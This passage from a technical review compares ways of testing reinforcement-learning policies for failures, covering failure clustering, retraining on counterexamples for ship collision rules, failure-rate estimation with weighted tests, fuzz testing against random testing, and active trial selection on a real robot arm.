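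−Σ p_i log₂ p_i / log₂ k

where p_i is the share of failures in cluster i. With two clusters, ten failures split 5–5 have an entropy of 100%, and ten split 9–1 have an entropy of 47%.

In Driving, the genetic algorithm's 42 failures had an entropy of only 13%, so most of them followed similar paths. Hill climbing found 11 failures with an entropy of 87%. Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing for this reason, even though it finds fewer failures.

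The result depends on the number of clusters, k. Using two clusters groups many different crashes together, while using forty separates small variations of the same crash. INDAGO chooses k with a formula that favors compact, well-separated clusters. Xu and colleagues report the number of clusters covered for every k from 2 to 40. With ranking, DreamTest covered the most clusters for almost every k in Parking and Humanoid, but in DonkeyCar it led only when k was large. The genetic algorithm again did badly in DonkeyCar. Its few novel failures covered 1.1 clusters per run, compared with 4.8 for ranking.

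*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) extends INDAGO to search for configurations that are both likely to fail and different from those already selected. It reports up to 83% more clusters of failures than INDAGO in the driving task and up to 40% more in Parking. The search still starts from training failures. When Xu and colleagues ran this search in Parking, it found 5.7 novel failures in 50 runs, hardly more than the 5.4 from the best single surrogate other than DreamTest. Its advantage in Parking may therefore be the variety of the failures more than their number.

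Clusters are also only a rough guide to causes, since the same steering mistake can make two cars leave the road in different places.

### Training on the failures

Testers can use the failures they find to improve the policy. Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on all the failing configurations they had found, and the policies learned to pass them. The configurations were therefore solvable, and the original failures were weaknesses in the policies. This result doesn't show how the retrained policies did on other configurations. Xu and colleagues suggest that a more varied set of failures could make retraining more effective, but they did not test this.

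*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2026) makes the search for failures part of training. It builds on earlier work that used *counterexamples*, scenarios in which the policy breaks a requirement. Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a braking assistant and an adaptive cruise control on such scenarios and reported that the controllers became safer. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021) used Bayesian optimisation to search for counterexamples. Müller and colleagues apply the approach to more complicated requirements from the international rules for preventing collisions at sea.

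The policy steers a ship towards a goal while a second ship crosses its path, approaches head-on or sails slowly ahead of it. In each case the rules require the policy's ship to give way. If the encounter lasts 60 seconds, the ship must turn by at least 20° within the next 75 seconds, and the risk of collision must end within 150 seconds.

The search controls how the second ship moves, but that ship must also obey the rules so that it can't force the policy to violate them. A scenario without an encounter satisfies the requirement automatically, so the search first tries to bring about an encounter and then to reduce the policy's safety margin.

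Each training round generates 16 new scenarios against the current policy, using up to 320 simulations per scenario to find a violation. These replace the oldest scenarios in a pool of 1,024, and the policy trains on random draws from this pool. Müller and colleagues tried three standard search methods, which gave similar results. Their baseline policy trained on random scenarios with the same algorithm, rewards and number of training steps. The comparison does not count the simulations used by the search, which can reach 5,120 per round.

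| | Trained on random scenarios | Trained on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested on random scenarios** | | |
| Encounters handled according to the rules | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| All scenarios without a violation | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Scenarios with an encounter | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Goal reached | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| **Tested on scenarios from the search** | | |
| Encounters handled according to the rules | 35.9% | at least 71.7% |

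The policies trained on counterexamples handled encounters much better but got into more of them, so the share of all random scenarios with a violation fell only from 4.3% to between 3.4% and 3.7%. They also reached the goal far less often, partly because they made wider turns to avoid the other ship. Their total reward on these scenarios was lower than the baseline's, even though the reward penalized breaking the rules. Some of this drop in performance may come from the training settings, which the researchers had tuned for the baseline.

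The large improvement in the last row is less convincing than it looks, because those test scenarios came from the pools used to train the counterexample policies, which gives these policies an advantage.

### How this differs from the 2011 loop

The loop by Fonteneau and colleagues relearns the policy before an experiment, using the predicted outcome, and again after it. Müller and colleagues test the current policy and update it only afterwards. They choose scenarios in which the policy breaks a rule, whether or not training on them would change its behaviour.

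This makes the search practical for neural networks, because each attempt requires only simulating a voyage of up to 20 minutes of ship time, not retraining the policy. But the search doesn't estimate how much the policy would learn from a scenario, so it could fill the pool with violations that training can't easily correct and miss scenarios that would improve the policy more.

With a neural network, a change in the policy is also weaker evidence that a failure has been corrected, because every round of training changes the network slightly, even if it goes on to make the same mistake. The tester has to run the scenario again to find out.

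### Failures that remain

A policy that passes the scenarios that exposed earlier failures may still have other failures. In the maritime study, the policies trained on counterexamples still broke the rules in 10% to 11% of encounters in random scenarios, and in up to 28% of encounters in scenarios from the search, where they had the advantage.

Training can also introduce new failures. In Parking, the finished policy failed on 20 configurations that it had passed during training. Some of the earlier passes may have been lucky, because policies try random actions while they learn, but the finished policy's failures were real. A tester who retrains a policy should therefore also rerun configurations that it used to pass.

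Searching again with the old surrogate is a weak check on the retrained policy, because that surrogate learned where earlier versions failed. If retraining moves the failures elsewhere, the surrogate may direct the search away from them. The retraining log can be used to update the surrogate, but it will mostly cover scenarios the tester had already found. To guarantee compliance, Müller and colleagues suggest adding a separate safeguard that overrides the policy whenever its next action would break a rule.

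## Chosen experiments compared with random and passive data

Choosing experiments takes computing time and makes the results harder to interpret, so it is justified only if it works better than two simpler options. A tester can use passive data, which was recorded without regard to the policy, or run new experiments drawn at random.

### What a fixed batch can miss

Passive data may miss the state-action pairs that matter, but choosing the pairs in advance doesn't always solve the problem. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2021) proves that for some systems, even the best-designed batch must be exponentially larger than the data an interactive learner needs, because the batch's designer must choose every state-action pair before seeing any results.

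In Zanette's construction, a safe action earns ½ and ends the run. The alternatives are risky actions, each an arrow of length at most 1 in a space of d dimensions, with no negative components. The system also has a hidden direction w, an arrow of length exactly 1. The better a risky action a lines up with w, the more likely the run is to continue, but the action earns a reward only if it lines up almost perfectly:

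reward = max(a·w − γ, 0)

Here a·w is the dot product of a and w, and γ is the discount factor. Each direction w comes in two versions. In one, the formula holds, and repeating the action w forever earns a discounted total of 1. In the other, every risky action earns 0, so the safe action is best. Choosing wrongly lowers the discounted total by ½ in either version.

If γ is 0.99, only actions within about 8° of w receive any reward. In eleven dimensions, Zanette's formula then gives a minimum of about 630,000 different actions for a batch to work for every w. With fewer, there is some w for which the two versions produce identical records, so the learner can only guess between them.

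An interactive learner needs 12 experiments. It first tries one action along each of the eleven axes and learns the corresponding component of w from the probability that the run continues. It then tries w itself and learns from the reward which version it faces. Zanette lets both learners see exact probabilities and rewards, so repeating the same experiments wouldn't help the batch learner.

A fixed batch could contain the same eleven exploratory records. Those records would be enough to locate the decisive experiment, but nobody would have run it. If the candidate policy takes the safe action, only an experiment close to w can show that a better policy exists.

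The theorem applies only to infinite horizons. With a horizon of T steps and the same kind of exact feedback, a batch of d × T well-chosen pairs is enough, so the theorem doesn't cover a 20-step problem such as the car on the hill. It also doesn't apply when the tester can list and record every state-action pair.

For more ordinary batches, Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much poor coverage can cost. Their learner fits a model to transitions drawn from some sampling distribution and then plans on the model. If it plans perfectly, its policy costs more than any rival policy by at most

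½ (c_learned + c_rival) × H × ε

The model's average error on the sampling distribution is ε, and H converts that error into total cost. Each c is a *coverage ratio*, the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the batch. If a policy spends 10% of its time at a pair that makes up 0.1% of the records, its coverage ratio is at least 100.

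The ratio c_rival is unavoidable, because a learner can't use a batch to match a good policy that visits regions with hardly any records. A large c_learned is a drawback of working from a single batch. If the model underestimates the cost of a thinly sampled region, the learned policy will steer the system there. Nobody knows the learned policy in advance, so uniform sampling is often the best design for a single batch, but the ratio can then be as large as the number of state-action pairs.

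Ross and Bagnell remove c_learned from the limit by collecting data in rounds. Half of each round's transitions come from the original sampling distribution and half from running the current policy. The learner then refits the model to all the data so far. Suppose c_learned is 200, c_rival is 2, each step costs between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.95 and ε is 0.01. For a single batch, the limit on the extra cost is 384, which is useless because no policy can cost more than 20 in total. Collecting data in rounds, with the same model error, lowers the limit to 7.6.

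Ross and Bagnell tested the method on three tasks with a simulated helicopter that has 21 state variables, repeating each experiment 20 times. Collecting data in rounds gave better policies than a fixed batch of the same size, whichever of three sampling distributions they used. In each of the two hovering tasks, the fixed batch did well with only one of the three distributions. An older method soon stopped improving, which they attribute to a lack of exploration. It used an expert's flights in the first round and only its own policies' flights afterwards.

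This procedure records what happens when the current policy runs, without searching for falsifiers. These records alone correct the model in the places the policy relies on. The procedure would therefore be a stronger baseline for a falsification method than the uniform sampling in the 2011 car-on-the-hill experiment.

### Estimating a failure rate

Random tests can show how often a policy fails, as well as whether it can fail. If a tester draws N independent tests, each a whole episode, from the conditions of use, the share that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate p.

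The tester can draw a conclusion even if nothing fails. A policy with failure rate p passes all N tests with probability (1 − p)^N. This falls to δ, which excludes the rate p at confidence 1 − δ, once N reaches about

ln(1/δ) / p

To exclude a failure rate of 0.001 with 95% confidence, a tester needs 2,996 runs without a failure. For a rate of 0.0001, the tester needs 29,957. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,744 runs in total to exclude a rate of 0.001.

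Unlike the number of tests needed to clear every combination of settings, these numbers don't grow as settings are added, so 2,996 random runs are enough for a car with five settings or a hundred. The tester also doesn't need a kernel or a Lipschitz constant. However, the result applies only to the distribution of conditions used in the tests. A failure rate measured with every kind of weather equally likely could differ greatly from the rate in a dry city.

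A search concentrates on likely failures, so the share of its tests that fail usually overstates the policy's failure rate in use. The tester can correct this by weighting each test by how common its conditions are in use, divided by how common they are among the tests. Suppose a robot arm operates in normal light 90% of the time and in dim light 10%. The tester suspects that dim light causes failures and runs 80 of 100 tests in it.

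| Light | Share of use | Tests | Failures | Weight of each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | 10% | 80 | 16 | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 |
| Normal | 90% | 20 | 1 | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 |

The unweighted failure rate is 17%. The weighted rate is

(16 × 0.125 + 1 × 4.5) / 100 = 6.5%

The weighted estimate is unbiased but not very precise. The single failure in normal light contributes 4.5 of the 6.5 percentage points, so the estimate would have been 2% if that run had passed. The standard error is about 4.4 points, compared with 2.5 for 100 random tests. By concentrating on dim light, the tester found 17 failures where random testing would have found six or seven, but estimated the overall failure rate less precisely.

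Weighting can also make the estimate more precise than one from random testing if nearly all failures occur in the conditions the tester tested most heavily. If the policy failed in only 0.1% of runs in normal light, the standard error would be 0.8 percentage points with this design and 1.4 with random tests.

To calculate the weights, the tester has to know the chance of selecting each kind of test, and that chance can't be zero for any conditions in which the policy might fail. Most searches don't meet this requirement. A rule that always runs the test with the lowest score gives every other test no chance of being selected at that step, and a search that modifies earlier failures may never reach some settings. A simple solution is to reserve part of the budget for random tests and estimate the failure rate from those alone. If 1,000 of 5,000 tests are random and none of the 1,000 fails,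 the tester can exclude a failure rate of 0.3% or higher at 95% confidence, even if the search finds failures with the other 4,000.

### Fuzz testing against random testing

*Fuzz testing* creates large numbers of tests, often by making small random changes, or mutations, to earlier ones. MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues published in 2022, applies it to learned policies. It keeps a pool of starting states and is more likely to mutate those where a small shift changes the total reward a lot. MDPFuzz adds a mutated state to the pool if the policy gets less total reward from it than from the original, or if the run passes through unfamiliar states. Pang and colleagues compared MDPFuzz with a simpler version that doesn't consider whether states are unfamiliar, but not with random testing.

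In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) rewrote both versions of MDPFuzz and compared them with random testing. Each method ran 5,000 tests on each of seven policies, with five repetitions, or three for the driving simulator CARLA. Both versions found more failures than random testing on six of the seven policies.

All three methods did equally well on the seventh policy, which lands a spacecraft. It fails from only about 0.5% of starting conditions, so 5,000 random tests should find about 25 failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped the failures with four million evenly spaced tests and found that they were denser in some regions than in others. A good search should be able to exploit this pattern, so they see the tie as a limitation of searching by mutation.

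The simpler version found at least as many failures as the full MDPFuzz on every policy, including 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance policy and 33% more on the CARLA policy. Measuring unfamiliarity more than doubled the total running time for every policy except the CARLA one.

The original results were the opposite, and errors in the original code may help explain why. In one task, the pool stored the final states of runs instead of their initial states, so new tests began when the task was already over. The code for the simpler version also calculated unfamiliarity without using it. If Pang and colleagues used that code in their comparison, the unused calculation would have reduced how much testing the simpler version could do in the fixed time they gave each method.

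A larger comparison, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, July 2026), gave random testing and five fuzzers, including an updated MDPFuzz, 12 hours each on three policies, and repeated everything five times. The policies drive an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), walk on two legs over rough ground (BipedalWalker) and drive through a simulated city (CARLA). A crash counted only if a second, independently trained policy could handle the same conditions, which excluded impossible tests. The table gives the average number of distinct crashes, with their share of all tests in brackets.

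| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |

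MDPFuzz found 2% more crashes than random testing on MountainCar, 49% more on BipedalWalker and 85% more on CARLA. Kang and colleagues report that this advantage is statistically significant across the three tasks combined, but BipedalWalker is the only individual task where it is clearly larger than the variation between runs. On CARLA, the standard deviation of MDPFuzz's crash count was 55% of its average. Random testing beat all four of the other fuzzers on MountainCar and BipedalWalker, and two of them on CARLA.

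Some of the low counts reflect how a fuzzer manages its starting points. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes on BipedalWalker in every repetition, the same as the number of starting points it received. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard starting points aggressively, and on the two simpler tasks they ran out well before the 12 hours ended.

The shares in brackets also show why a tester can't use a fuzzer's results as the policy's failure rate. Before the comparison, Kang and colleagues ran 1,000 random tests on each policy and measured failure rates of 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2%. Random testing produced similar rates in the main experiment, but more than 15% of MDPFuzz's tests on CARLA ended in a crash.

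The ranking depends on how long a test takes. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz, which searches for crashes that differ from one another, produced three times as many crashes per test as random testing. It still found fewer crashes in 12 hours, because it ran less than a third as many tests. A random test took about a tenth of a second. If every test had taken 0.014 seconds longer and the crash rates had stayed the same, the two methods would have found the same number of crashes. With a physical robot, where a test takes a minute or more, QDFuzz's extra computing time would hardly matter.

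Random testing is enough to find a single failure in any of these policies. At the rates in the table, it finds its first crash after about eight seconds on MountainCar, five seconds on BipedalWalker and five minutes on CARLA. A fuzzer would be more useful for a policy that fails once in a million runs, but the comparison includes no policy that reliable.

A method can also find more crashes but fewer kinds of crash. Kang and colleagues grouped similar runs into clusters. On CARLA, random testing found about half as many crashes as MDPFuzz, but they fell into 6.2 clusters on average, compared with 2 for MDPFuzz. The methods rarely found crashes from the same starting points, so a tester could cover more by combining them.

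Random tests are also useful for checking repairs, because repeating the search that found the original crashes can miss new failures. Kang and colleagues continued training the walking policy on the crashes from each method and then ran the methods again. After the policy was trained on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes than before, but MDPFuzz found 31% more, and the number of failures in the 1,000 random tests rose from 16 to 19. Fifteen of the 19 were in tests the policy had previously passed, so the training had corrected about a dozen of the original failures but introduced 15 new ones.

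### Choosing trials for real robots

Even a modest reduction in the number of tests is valuable when a person has to reset the equipment after each one. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested a robot arm on three tabletop tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position, the table height and the camera position, which gave 723 to 804 workable combinations per task. They ran all 2,331 combinations on the real arm, at about a minute each, and scored how far the robot got with the task.

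They then used these results to simulate testers limited to 100 trials per task. The active tester starts with 30 random trials and fits a surrogate that predicts the score for every combination, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It then runs the trial expected to give the most information, refits the surrogate and repeats. Liao and colleagues tried several surrogates and several ways of measuring information, one of which works much like the novelty score of Shyam and colleagues.

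The random tester fits a surrogate to 100 random trials. The active tester typically predicted the scores as accurately after 60 to 80 trials, which saved 20 to 40 minutes per task. It saved 50 to 65 trials by a measure that also rewards realistic estimates of uncertainty. Its results also varied less between repetitions, which is useful because a real evaluation usually happens only once. Liao and colleagues still call random testing a strong baseline, and not every active method beat it. They identified the best combination of surrogate and measure after seeing the results, so a tester with a new task might save less.

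The simulation reuses one recorded outcome for each combination. Liao and colleagues consider this reasonable because the robot behaved consistently when they repeated trials. The simulation also ignores differences in setup time, although moving a camera may take longer than moving a block. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) accounts for the effort each experiment takes when choosing trials for several policies and many tasks.

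The active tester aims to map performance accurately, so it may run trials on uncertain combinations that the robot will probably handle well. A tester looking for failures would favour combinations with low predicted scores. Liao and colleagues measure the map's accuracy, not how soon each method finds a failure, so their savings don't carry over directly to falsification.

The tester can also estimate average performance from chosen trials by averaging the surrogate's predictions over all combinations, which doesn't require knowing the chance of selecting each trial. But the accuracy of this estimate depends on the surrogate, whereas the average of random trials is unbiased however performance varies across combinations.

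Liao and colleagues also found that collecting extra training demonstrations on the lowest-scoring combinations was not the best way to improve the policy. The robot got worse at some combinations despite having more demonstrations.

### Terms of a fair comparison

A comparison should give every method the same number of real experiments and count all of them. MDPFuzz, for example, runs the policy a second time from a slightly shifted state for every state it adds to its pool, and those runs should count. The 30 random trials that start the robot search also belong in its budget, and Liao and colleagues include them. A method that learns from a training log begins with thousands of episodes that a random tester doesn't use. Those episodes should count too, unless the log already exists.

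Comparisons should report computing time separately from the number of transitions or tests. The 2011 car-on-the-hill result and the min-max rule's 40 transitions against 80 are measured only in real transitions, while Kang and colleagues fix the time and let the number of tests vary. They report both the time and the number of tests, so readers can work out how QDFuzz would do with slower tests. A fixed time limit also favors methods with more efficient code, a problem that shared software can reduce. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that runs random, search-based and other kinds of tests through the same interface.

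The number of failures found depends on how distinct failures are defined. Kang and colleagues treat crashes as distinct if either the starting point or the path differs, so two nearly identical collisions count as two failures. The DreamTest evaluation was stricter in one respect because it excluded copies of failures already in the training log. It is best to report both the raw count and the number of clusters, because MDPFuzz does better than random testing on CARLA by one of these measures and worse by the other.

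Five repetitions may be too few. If results vary as much as MDPFuzz's did on CARLA, a study would need about a dozen repetitions of each method to have a good chance of confirming an 85% advantage, and many more to confirm a smaller one.

The random baseline should draw its settings from a sensible region. In the MountainCar task, Kang and colleagues vary only the starting position and fix the speed, because some combinations of position and speed are not valid tests. Narrowing the region can help random testing as much as a search does. If half of all settings could never cause a failure and the tester excluded them, random testing would find failures twice as often. MDPFuzz's crash rate per test was between 1.4 and 2.3 times that of random testing, so a tester with some knowledge of the system might match it without a search. The tester has to choose the region before seeing where the failures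 are, and every method should use the same region.

When each experiment is a single transition, it may be sensible to draw random experiments from near the states the policy is likely to visit. Neither the car-on-the-hill experiment nor BARL's evaluation included this baseline.
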